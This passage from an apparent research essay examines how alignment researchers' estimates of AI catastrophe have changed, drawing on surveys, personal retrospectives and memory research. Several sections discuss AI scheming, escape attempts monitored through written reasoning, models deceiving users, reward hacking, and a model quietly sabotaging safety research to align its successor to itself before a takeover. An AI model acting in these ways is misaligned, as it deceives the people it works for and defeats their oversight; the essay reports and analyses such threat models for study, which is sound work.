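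A panel member's forecast of the share who will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from her own probability of rapid progress, unless everyone on the panel is sure to agree about what happened. Suppose she thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 15% would choose it even if it had not. If she gives rapid progress a 12% chance, she should expect 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%, or about 23%, of the panel to choose it, which is nearly double her own probability. In a later wave, her forecast could rise to 30% because she had come to expect faster progress, or because she had met some of her fellow panellists and found them easily impressed. AE Studio's respondents were poor judges of what their colleagues believed, so asking researchers to predict their colleagues' answers is a bad way to track their own views.

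An earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, tested directly whether argument changes people's estimates. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated the chance of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, Grace and colleagues list a median of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among experts on AI and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally. These estimates changed little over months of argument. A follow-up brought sceptical and worried participants together to find out why they disagreed, and their estimates also changed little.

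This is the strongest evidence so far that individuals hold on to their estimates of AI risk. The participants had more time, more reason to listen and better-informed opponents than most people have when they read a persuasive essay. But the tournament tested the effect of argument, whereas the claim about alignment researchers is that they responded to working systems. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and a superforecaster whom debate did not persuade in 2022 might have changed their estimate considerably after using it for a year.

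The groups were also small. The statistical uncertainty around the AI experts' median of 3% ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so a second group of the same kind could have given a median several times higher or lower. This matters less for a panel, which compares each person's answer with their earlier one, than for two fresh samples.

### No repeated poll of alignment researchers

Nobody appears to have published a poll that put the same questions to alignment researchers on two dates, whether or not the same people answered. The surveys of 2020, 2021 and 2024 were each run once, and no earlier survey used the same questions as the February 2026 summit survey. The polls that have been repeated were of other groups, namely published AI researchers, forecasters, experts of many kinds and a lecture audience.

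The nearest substitute would be to extract the most interested respondents from each wave of the Expert Survey, whose anonymised data are public. In 2023 about 286 people said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the proportion was similar in earlier waves, there would be about 76 such people in 2022 and 36 in 2016, and fewer for questions that went to only part of the sample. Many would be interested in jobs or inequality rather than alignment. If the publicity around ChatGPT interested more researchers in the subject, the group would also have grown, and its average answer could have changed because of who joined.

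## What researchers say when they describe their own changes of view

Nobody has polled the same alignment researchers twice, so most evidence about how individuals' views have changed comes from their own written accounts. The most detailed accounts let readers distinguish a change in someone's probability estimates from a change in their threat model, research taste or general picture.

### Jenner: less fear of scheming, about the same fear overall

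Erik Jenner started a PhD in AI safety in 2022. About a year and a half later, he described how his thinking had shifted in *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* (Jenner, 2024). His threat model changed most clearly on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people who run it. He had become less worried that the first AI systems able to transform the economy would scheme, as long as people were reasonably careful.

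He credits much of the change to Redwood Research's writing on control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to do harm. He thought it likely enough that the first systems to automate research would still do their best work by reasoning in writing. Developers can also make escaping from a company's computers harder than doing useful research. A system trying to escape would then have to work out its plan in writing, where people could read it.

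Yet Jenner was "not much more optimistic" overall, because other dangers had become more vivid to him. Companies might neglect even simple precautions, or people might use the early systems safely and then fail with more capable ones. He had never judged these outcomes unlikely, but he hadn't thought about them much.

Jenner's taste in research moved from theory towards experiments, mainly because he had come to think that theoretical work is rarely useful and even harder to do well than he had expected. His opinion of experiments had also improved, but this mattered less. He found that he had been mostly wrong to think experimental work didn't suit him. He had also become somewhat less keen on other people doing theory, with a few exceptions, so he had changed his mind about the work itself as well as about what suited him.

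His overall view also changed. At the start of his PhD he had written that, if things went well, "at some point we'll basically have a plan for aligning AI", with many technical problems left to solve. By 2024 he found this a strange way to put it. He now expected a long period in which researchers keep improving their methods to stay ahead of the systems. He had also stopped thinking of the future as either utopia or everyone dying, and gave much more weight to outcomes in between, such as an AI that takes over most of the universe but leaves people alive.

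It seems fairer to call Jenner's change of view a revision than a conversion. Several of his answers moved together, as they would in a conversion, but he says his views had not changed radically and had probably changed less than in the year and a half before his PhD. If he did convert, it was probably in that earlier period, which his account doesn't cover.

Jenner ranks his own research experience as the main cause of his changes of view, followed by reading, conversations with people in Berkeley and further thought. Language models had little influence. GPT-4 seemed about as impressive as he had expected, and the steady progress of such models mostly made him expect powerful AI slightly sooner. One reader proposed a social explanation for his changes, and Jenner accepted that it probably accounted for some of them.

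### Chan: from sudden takeoff to gradual progress

Lawrence Chan borrowed Jenner's format for *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* (Chan, 2024), which begins in autumn 2018, when he started his own PhD. He says he held a 2018-era MIRI worldview then, and his overall view has changed much more than Jenner's.

In 2018 Chan thought that AGI would need many "key insights" about intelligence that nobody yet had. He expected it to arrive late, because insights are slow to come, and suddenly, because one missing insight might turn a weak system into a strong one. Before GPT-2 appeared in 2019, he didn't accept that training larger models on more data would keep improving them until they behaved intelligently. He has since come to think that fewer insights are needed and that progress will be gradual. He now expects human-level AI by about 2035, whereas in 2018 he "would've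 probably said" 2050–60.

This is a conversion on any reasonable definition, because giving up one assumption changed his answers to several questions. One of its causes was a language model, GPT-2, which came out before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT, so the shift began earlier than the usual account suggests.

Chan says his p(doom) fell substantially, but he gives no figures. He offers three reasons, and only the last is about how hard alignment is. Many more people now work on AI safety (perhaps 300 to 1,000, compared with about 20 in 2018), governments may slow the arrival of AGI, and improvised methods with little theory behind them may keep working on powerful systems.

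His threat model broadened. Like Jenner, he used to imagine either an AI that instantly defeats humanity or a utopia without scarcity. He now takes misuse more seriously, partly because a slower rise in capability leaves people more time to misuse powerful systems. He also used to think solving the technical problem was necessary and sufficient to prevent catastrophe. By 2024 he doubted people would solve it without help from AI, and thought they would also need governance.

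Chan used to think that inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from how they behave, was one of the most important problems to work on. He now thinks that most of his work on using it to teach AI human values was basically useless. He has come to think more highly of quick experiments, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of AI to do alignment research.

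In listing his opinions on AI development, Chan said he was withholding some beliefs about the companies that build the largest models. When a reader asked why, he explained that he did not want to risk annoying METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, without first checking with its communications staff, and he did not think checking was worth their time. The omission matters because trust in AI companies can change a researcher's p(doom) as much as technical progress can, and readers can't tell whether Chan's trust had risen or fallen.

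### Dalrymple: back to an old belief

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers described becoming more optimistic, and they attributed the change to language models much more directly than Jenner and Chan had in 2024. David Dalrymple's change was the most dramatic. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. He was then running a £59 million programme at ARIA that assumed advanced AI was unsafe. The programme aimed to keep such a system in a sealed environment and let out only products that came with a mathematical proof of their safety.

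Dalrymple divides the history of his beliefs into three periods in *Dialogue* (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour. From 1999 to 2012 he believed that a machine better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. From 2016 to 2023 he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that a machine can be skilled at strategy without understanding morality.

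He still thinks one can exist without the other, but now believes that the most efficient way to build strategic skill is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct their inconsistencies. He argues that a system that does this will come to understand what it means to be good, and that the leading models reached that understanding somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Getting a system to act on that understanding is still a separate task, but he now thinks it is much easier than he used to.

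The general view of the researcher known online as davidad changed twice, and the second change largely returned him to where he had started. In 2012 he wrote on LessWrong that he was not worried about AI risk because minds would naturally come to value something like sophistication. He later retracted those comments. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad), a dialogue from January 2026, he was tempted to withdraw the retraction.

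Dalrymple's case is stronger evidence than Jenner's or Chan's that language models convert people, because he names the models as the cause and they changed his most basic assumptions. But the evidence that persuaded him is hard for anyone else to assess. He says his confidence returned because he talked to language models about morality, and admits that this would have made him suspicious as recently as 2024. Late that year he was publicly advising people against such conversations. Alfour replied that he had expected something like this, and that in his experience models regularly lie. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive their users, but thought they had grasped the concept of goodness in the way a student can grasp calculus and still make mistakes in an exam.

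By the time he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution podcast later in 2026, in the episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he had left ARIA and his p(doom) was below 5%. The remaining risk included biological attacks, a military first strike, a war between two coalitions of AI systems, and the possibility that he was wrong about AI becoming wise. His research advice had also changed. He wanted companies to stop rewarding models for passing automatic checks, because he thought this taught them to deceive, and to let models judge their own work by principles written in ordinary language.

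His p(doom) of below 5% also depends on what he counts as doom. The programme's notes quote him as calling the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable", and he does not consider it necessarily bad. In January he had already rejected the idea that recognisably human systems should keep control of the future. If he had taken the February 2026 summit's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment literally, he might have given an answer near 100%.

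### Garriga-Alonso and the case for stopping

Adrià Garriga-Alonso acted on what he concluded from language models. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he suggests that people work on other problems, including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism.

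He hedges more than the title suggests. He calls himself "fairly convinced", invites readers to attack his weak points, and still wants researchers to "do all the obvious things for alignment". He also raises the most serious objection, that present models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide plans to take over in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen such plans there.

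In the discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that models lied to him every day, and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had apparently invented quotations from a long PDF. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, the model failed to read the file but still gave him a short quotation. He called the result "a bit of an update". In a footnote on another subject, he later described one of his remarks as naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

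The post is less informative about what he used to believe, because he mostly compares the behaviour of today's models with the classical theory's predictions and rarely with his own. An exception is reward hacking (exploiting flaws in training scores), which has been much rarer than he "would have expected". His resignation shows that he means what he says now, but not how much his views have changed.

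A fall in p(doom) doesn't always lead to such relaxed advice. *How hard a problem is alignment* reports that its author's p(doom) has come down over the past five years or so, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. These reasons are similar to Garriga-Alonso's, but the author would give a young researcher the opposite advice. The author guesses that the field has done only 10–20% of the work and will not finish in time at its present rate, and so wants it to grow more than twice as fast.

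### Hubinger: the same observations, no conversion

Evan Hubinger agrees with the optimists that current models are well aligned, but in his 2025 essay he keeps the three threat models he presented in early 2024.

His exchange with Garriga-Alonso in the comments on that essay shows why the same models have changed the mind of one but not the other. Garriga-Alonso argues, roughly by mathematical induction, that researchers have one well-aligned model, which can help them supervise the next, only slightly more capable one, and that model can help with the one after. He thinks mistakes along the way are survivable because no single new model will be strong enough to take over the world.

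Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, that it has a reasonable chance of working, and that one new model is unlikely to be able to seize power. But he worries that a misaligned model would not need to, because companies will probably use each model to help design its successor. It could quietly sabotage the safety research and align the successor to itself, leaving any takeover to a later system. He adds that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing and each step of the induction is harder than the last.

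Another commenter disputed the word "exponential", arguing that whether capability grows exponentially or linearly depends on the units, since the logarithm of an exponential measure is linear. Scores based on how often one model beats another, for example, have risen at a fairly steady rate. Hubinger replied that the length of task a model can complete and the revenue from AI have both grown exponentially. He conceded that it was tricky to infer from such figures how difficult a model is to supervise.

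Both men expect the next few models to behave well, so more good behaviour of the kind already seen will do little to settle their disagreement. Hubinger would learn more from a test of whether people can supervise a system that outperforms them, and he thinks nobody has yet run a serious version of that test.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has changed his mind about a detail but kept his general view. He told the publication Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models with weaker ones had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He still expects many methods to stop working once models are far more capable than humans.

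### Christiano's numbers from 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano seems to have moved the other way, and he has left an unusually good record of his views. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. That month, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as someone who had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and "be made safe", but who now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of it very soon.

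In November he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as opening with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. His estimates are hard to compare, so these remarks may not be the reversal they appear to be.

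| Date | Outcome | Condition | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% |
| 2023 | Takeover by AI that people built | No effort to avoid it | None | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control | None | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | Development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
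| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | None | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Christiano used "takeover" in much the same sense in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he meant that AI systems govern the world after people have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. In 2026 he meant that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. Neither definition requires anyone to die. In 2023 he also estimated a 20% probability that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that period by any route.

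The time limits explain much of the apparent change. If Christiano's total probability of takeover had stayed at 22% but he had come to expect powerful AI within a few years, most of that 22% would fall in those years, and 15% by late 2029 would be roughly the expected figure. The September figures in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) are therefore compatible with no change in how dangerous he thinks the technology is.

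In 2023 he had already put the risk at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. In November 2026 he gave roughly the same odds, a "coin flip", if companies developed AI as fast as possible. The conditions differ, because a company could move at full speed and still spend heavily on safety, and only the later estimate has a deadline. But comparing the coin flip with the unconditional 22% would mean comparing a worst case with an average over all cases.

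A 15% risk overall and a 50% risk at full speed can both be right. For example, if full speed had a 20% chance of happening and the risk were 6% otherwise, the total would be about 15%. Christiano hasn't published such a breakdown. In the lecture he hoped that governments would intervene, but thought the risk would still be "exceptionally high" if they did. Many people would call a 6% chance of losing control of the world exceptionally high, but he may well have had a larger number in mind.

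Paul Christiano's one-year estimate of AI takeover risk may not have changed between September, when it was 4%, and mid-November, when it was reported as about 10%. On 16 November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The next day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this into a single figure. But people often compare small probabilities by ratio, and by that measure 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10% is 2.5 times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. He could therefore have said the same thing in September without contradicting himself.

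Still, he probably had become more worried. Constantin lists the reasons he gave for changing his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed. In September he had written only that it might take several months to several years before AI could fully automate AI research. He also thought the one-year risk would rise to significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions.

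His own warnings about precision apply to all these comparisons. In 2023 he told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and explained that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything. By that standard, the difference between 22% and 15% is not evidence that his view changed. The change in dates is much too large to dismiss this way. He told Patel that what had been a hypothetical risk at some point in the future was now a severe risk over the next six to twelve months.

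He has also changed his mind about reinforcement learning, and then apparently returned to his earlier view. In 2018 and 2019 he expected developers to spend most of their computing power on training by trial and error over long tasks, and feared that this would make alignment harder. By 2023 language models had advanced greatly with much less of this training than he had expected. He acknowledged that he had been wrong and took the result as some evidence that alignment would be easier. In his 2026 statement he again makes the danger of reinforcement learning central. He writes that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents have shown that the danger is more than theoretical.

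### Memory against the record

Christiano was worried about reinforcement learning in both 2019 and 2026, so someone who asked him only in those years might have concluded that his view had not changed. Someone who compared Dalrymple's views in 2012 and 2026 would likewise miss that he had lost his early optimism and later regained it. Accounts of the form "I used to think this, and now I think that" describe only two positions, so they tend to leave out changes that a person later reversed, which a series of dated statements would preserve.

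Dated statements are also better evidence of what a person believed at each point. People describing an old opinion know things they didn't know when they held it, which can make the opinion seem more foolish or more far-sighted than it was. Jenner could see how far he had moved on the idea of "solving" alignment because he had his old sentence to quote. Chan's 2050–60, by contrast, is his 2024 estimate of what he would have answered in 2018.

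Within a single year, Dalrymple gave two different accounts of what had alarmed him about AI. In January 2026 he said it was AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On the podcast a few months later he said it was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that, unlike the original AlphaGo, did not learn from human games. The second account fits his present theory better, because he now believes that learning from human culture sets AI on the right path. He may only have been more precise the second time, but the two recollections alone are not enough to tell.

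His earlier p(doom) is uncertain for a similar reason. Transformer gives 40–50% as his starting figure in January 2026, while the podcast's introduction, written by Anthropic's model Fable 5, describes a fall from "the seventies in 2022". Both could be right if his estimate had already dropped by 20 or 30 points before the much-reported fall. In that case, a good part of his change came before the 2025 conversations with models that he credits for it.

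Other people's memories of a researcher can also be wrong. Semafor's description of Christiano as someone who expected AI to "be made safe" makes his recent warnings look like a conversion, but he was not confident of a good outcome three years earlier, when he gave a 46% chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future. Readers of his September statement also disagreed about his earlier views. One remembered him as the leading proponent of the view that alignment was comparatively easy, but the same discussion includes a passage from 2016 in which he was "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble.

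In 2023, a critic argued that alignment researchers had failed to foresee how well language models would understand human values. Christiano replied by summarizing his own writing from 2014 to 2020, and urged readers to look at the originals. He had repeatedly predicted that AI systems would know which actions people approve of long before they became dangerous. His main fears had been that systems would propose actions too complicated for people to judge, or would behave well only until they were strong enough to stop behaving well. In a 2015 post, he had also expected agents built from language models to work well, though he overestimated how much they would need to break their tasks into pieces.

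The critic conceded that he had overgeneralized about the field. If Christiano's summary is accurate, he had expected language models to understand human values, so the discovery that they do should not have reassured him much. The claim that this discovery surprised the field depends on researchers having predicted the opposite, and each researcher who had not weakens it.

Even a check like this depends partly on trust. Christiano chose which of his old posts to summarise, admitted that his reading of them was probably very biased, and asked readers to send him passages that contradicted it. Readers also couldn't check some of his evidence. He says that by 2017 he expected human feedback to work well with language models, but that this showed in his choice of research and in discussions inside OpenAI, and not clearly in his public writing. He also reread some careful forecasts that he had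 made and shared in autumn 2018. They included a 7.5% chance that by 2028 AI would transform the world through training on short tasks, which is roughly how language models went on to develop. He thought the forecasts had held up reasonably well.

Christiano's September statement may also not be fully frank. He wrote it as a new director of OpenAI's nonprofit, and some readers thought he had softened it for that reason. If so, part of the increase in alarm between September and November, when he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen, could be due to the change of setting. Having several statements made to different audiences would remedy this. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, helps by publishing yearly updates to his research plan, so each version is on record before he knows how the next year will turn out.

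Of the six people below, only Hubinger and Christiano put their earlier estimates on record at the time, and neither has become an optimist.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Did the person record the earlier view at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Jenner | A plan would one day largely solve alignment (2022) | Steady improvement; less fear of early scheming; "not much more optimistic" (2024) | In part: he quotes one sentence |
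| Lawrence Chan | Sudden takeoff; human-level AI around 2050–60 (2018) | Gradual progress; human-level AI by 2035; lower p(doom) (2024) | No: he relies on memory |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Would have expected more reward hacking | Current methods will probably be enough (2025) | No: he mentions it in passing |
| David Dalrymple | Unworried (2012); later 40–50% risk of extinction | 5–8%, then under 5% (2026) | In part: the 2012 comments are on record, but the 40–50% comes from a 2026 report |
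| Evan Hubinger | Three routes to catastrophe, the likeliest at 20–25% (early 2024) | The same three routes; the hard part is still to come (2025) | Yes: in a presentation |
| Paul Christiano | 22% chance of takeover, no time limit (2023) | 15% within three years (September 2026); "high risk" within three years (November 2026) | Yes: in a public post |

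## How memory rebuilds earlier opinions

Lawrence Chan believes that in 2018 he would have predicted human-level AI around 2050–60. He is relying on memory alone, and so is much of what other researchers write about their past opinions. Psychologists have tested how reliable such memories are by recording someone's opinion, waiting or trying to change it, then asking the person what it used to be and comparing the answer with the record.

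### Changes that people failed to notice

George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported the best-known test in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), and Nisbett and Wilson describe it in detail in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they gathered the students in groups of three who all supported busing or all opposed it. A fourth student in each group secretly worked for the experimenters and argued persistently for the other side.

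The arguments made opponents of busing much less opposed and turned most supporters against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they still had the questionnaires and would check. Students in a control group remembered accurately. The original opponents remembered having been much friendlier to busing than they really were. The original supporters remembered having been, on average, against it, and more opposed than the original opponents remembered being. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position. Most said that it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

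Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell found in 1970 that students whose opinions had changed remembered their earlier opinions as being close to their new ones. The students favoured student control of the university curriculum but agreed to write an essay against it. According to *The Totalitarian Ego* (Greenwald, 1980), their opinions moved by about 10 points on a 60-point scale, and when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, their answers were wrong by about the same amount.

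In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), Gregory Markus tested how well people remembered their political opinions after nine years. He used data from an American panel that began in 1965 with 1,669 final-year students at 97 high schools and one or both of each student's parents. In 1973 the panel's members gave their positions on issues such as the legalisation of marijuana. In 1982 they gave their current positions and tried to recall their 1973 answers. On most issues, their recalled positions were closer to their 1982 positions than to their actual 1973 answers. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern when people who worked from home recalled how they had once rated their work. On every aspect measured, the recalled rating tended to be closer to the current rating than to the original one.

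Some of these mismatches may arise because the original answers didn't reflect settled opinions. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost at random over time. Someone who ticked a box without much thought in 1973 had no real opinion to remember in 1982. This is less of a problem for alignment researchers' main beliefs, which they have argued about for years, than for their probability estimates, which may be as unstable as Paul Christiano warned his own were.

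### Forecasts that improve in memory

Many opinions about alignment are forecasts, and researchers looking back on them now know how some turned out. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 article, measured how such knowledge affects people's judgments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group, as the true one, so three of these groups read a false statement.

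Among English-speaking students in Jerusalem, those who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who believed that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events, and estimates for the reported outcome were higher in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

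In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had been told an outcome gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not. People therefore misjudge what others expected about as badly as what they would have expected themselves. This is a reason to distrust statements about what "everyone in the field" believed in 2015.

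These students were imagining a forecast they had never made, but Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory for real ones. On the eve of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) give the example of participants who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Mao and later recalled thinking it likely. The original forecasts had contained many surprises, in which events that people had considered almost impossible did occur, but almost none of these remained in the remembered forecasts.

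This matters for the claim that language models changed researchers' minds. Suppose that in 2018 a researcher gave a 10% chance that a model trained to predict text would follow plain English instructions within five years. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, with a larger effect for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If the researcher's memory only doubled the odds, he would recall a forecast of 18%. He would remember being less surprised than he was, and would have less reason to ask which of his assumptions had failed. Fischhoff likewise argued that people who underestimate past surprises don't test their beliefs hard enough.

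Hindsight bias, as psychologists call this effect, is less uniform than the early results suggest. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list of replication attempts, records one success and two failures for Fischhoff's article and does not include Goethals and Reckman's. The wording of the task also matters. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 59% when asked to judge it with that knowledge. When the experimenters then asked them to judge it as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual effect of hindsight.

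*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) found that participants misremembered their own earlier expectations. After they learned an outcome, the expectations they recalled shifted towards it by an average of 7.2 points, even though they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before.

Recalled expectations can also shift away from what happened. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (2026) describes how Americans, a week after the 2024 presidential election, remembered their predictions. Supporters of Kamala Harris, who lost, remembered giving her a better chance than they had. Supporters of Donald Trump, who won, remembered being more pessimistic than they had been. One explanation in the paper is that people adjust their memory of the forecast to explain how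 they feel now, since a defeat hurts more if one expected to win. An alignment researcher who now feels relieved might likewise remember having been more frightened than he was.

### Memory follows a theory of change

Greenwald noted in 1980 that people might also remember improvements that never took place, but he found little research on it. Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They randomly assigned students who wanted to join a study-skills course to either the course or a waiting list. All the students rated their own skills at the start and tried to recall those ratings three weeks later. Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported, while those on the waiting list showed no such tendency. The course did not raise grades, but the students who took it believed they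 had improved, and remembering their earlier skills as worse fit that belief.

Ross explained both kinds of error in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989). When people try to recall an earlier opinion or trait, they often start from their present one, because it is easier to bring to mind. They then judge whether they used to be different by relying on a theory, usually unspoken, about which opinions and traits stay the same and what changes them. Few people expect their politics to change in two weeks, so Goethals and Reckman's students remembered no change. Conway and Ross's students remembered a change that their course had not produced, because people expect a course to teach them something.

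The account can be put roughly in symbols. Suppose that a recalled opinion is a mixture of the true old opinion, with weight λ, and a reconstruction made by starting from the present opinion and undoing the change that the person believes in. Subtracting the recalled opinion from the present one gives:

reported change = λ × actual change + (1 − λ) × believed change

If memory is perfect, λ is 1 and the theory has no effect. Bem and McConnell's students behaved as if λ and the believed change were both close to zero. The table shows three researchers whose recalled estimates of p(doom) give equal weight to memory and the theory, so λ is one half.

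| Estimate then | Estimate now | Fall the person believes in | Estimate recalled | Fall reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | None | 30% | 10 points |
| 40% | 20% | 30 points | 45% | 25 points |
| 20% | 20% | 30 points | 35% | 15 points |

The researcher whose estimate never moved reports a larger fall than the one who halved his estimate but thinks of himself as consistent. Correcting a report therefore requires knowing which way the person's theory about their own views biases their memory, as well as knowing that memory is unreliable.

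### Which error to expect from which source

Recall questions in surveys can lead people to overstate or understate how much their views have changed, depending on the wording. In the survey where 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, the question asked them to compare their present view with their view in their first year in the field. People tend to think they were naive when they started, and by 2020 many respondents would have known that the scenario had lost favour. Both beliefs would tend to exaggerate the reported fall. A question such as "Have you been broadly right about AI?" would instead encourage people to remember their old views as close to their present ones.

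Retrospectives tend to exaggerate change, because the people who write them already believe their views have changed. Researchers who changed their views without noticing, as Goethals and Reckman's students did, mostly don't write retrospectives, because they aren't aware of any change to describe.

Statements such as "I always expected this" can instead hide a real change of view. People make them in interviews and arguments after an event, when hindsight and pride both favour consistency. The election study suggests that claims of astonishment also need checking. Panels and dated statements avoid these errors, though any careless answers remain in the record.

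### Converts and their stories

Sociologists met the same problem when studying religious conversion. James Beckford's *Accounting for Conversion* (1978) examined how Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain described joining the movement. They described gradual progress through study and effort, in which sudden emotional experience played little part. This matched the movement's own teaching about how people come to the truth. A member of an evangelical church that expects a moment of rebirth would probably describe the same months differently.

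David Snow and Richard Machalek reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984). They argued that converts reinterpret their past in the terms of the group they joined, and that their accounts change over time. In their view, sociologists should treat such accounts as something to explain rather than as objective evidence of what caused the conversion.

Alignment researchers also have a shared form for these stories. The best-known essays on LessWrong treat changing one's mind in response to evidence as a virtue, and Chan took the format of his retrospective from Erik Jenner's. The form suits arguments, experiments and admitted mistakes better than the influence of a new employer or new friends. Jenner discussed social influence only after a reader suggested it.

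Alignment researchers resemble these converts only partly. A Witness joins one organisation with one doctrine, whereas researchers who change their views reach different conclusions, and their readers include people who disagree with them, some of whom remember their old posts and will quote them. The research on converts also casts more doubt on their explanations than on the change itself, since Beckford's subjects really had become Jehovah's Witnesses.

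### What notes and reasons can add

Researchers have more to go on than a student trying to remember a questionnaire, because many have published posts, given talks or kept notes that they can check, as Jenner did. An opinion that someone has defended in public for years is probably also easier to remember than an answer on a form. Even without notes, memory can be accurate, as it was for the control group in Goethals and Reckman's experiment. It is least reliable when an opinion has changed or the person has a strong reason to think it has, and most retrospectives deal with such cases.

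Alignment researchers also know about these experiments. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, describes Fischhoff's Gurkha study to the audience that writes and reads retrospectives. Knowing about the bias may prompt people to look up what they wrote. It is less likely to help people who have no record to check, since Fischhoff's students did little better when he told them to set the outcome aside.

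The reasons in a retrospective can also be valuable even if they weren't what changed the writer's mind. Readers can assess Jenner's argument about why an escaping AI might have to plan in writing, for example, without trusting his memory.

It is harder to judge whether a stated reason was the cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within about 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had established was useless. Everyone who saw it before the real hint said that it had helped, and denied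 that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own thinking largely by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice. A striking new language model is easy to notice and, in a field where people admire evidence, a plausible reason to change one's view, so researchers will readily name it. They may well be right, but they would probably give the same answer even if a respected colleague had done more to persuade them.

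### Testing a retrospective against the record

An outsider could check how well alignment researchers remember their views by comparing their retrospectives with what they wrote at the time.

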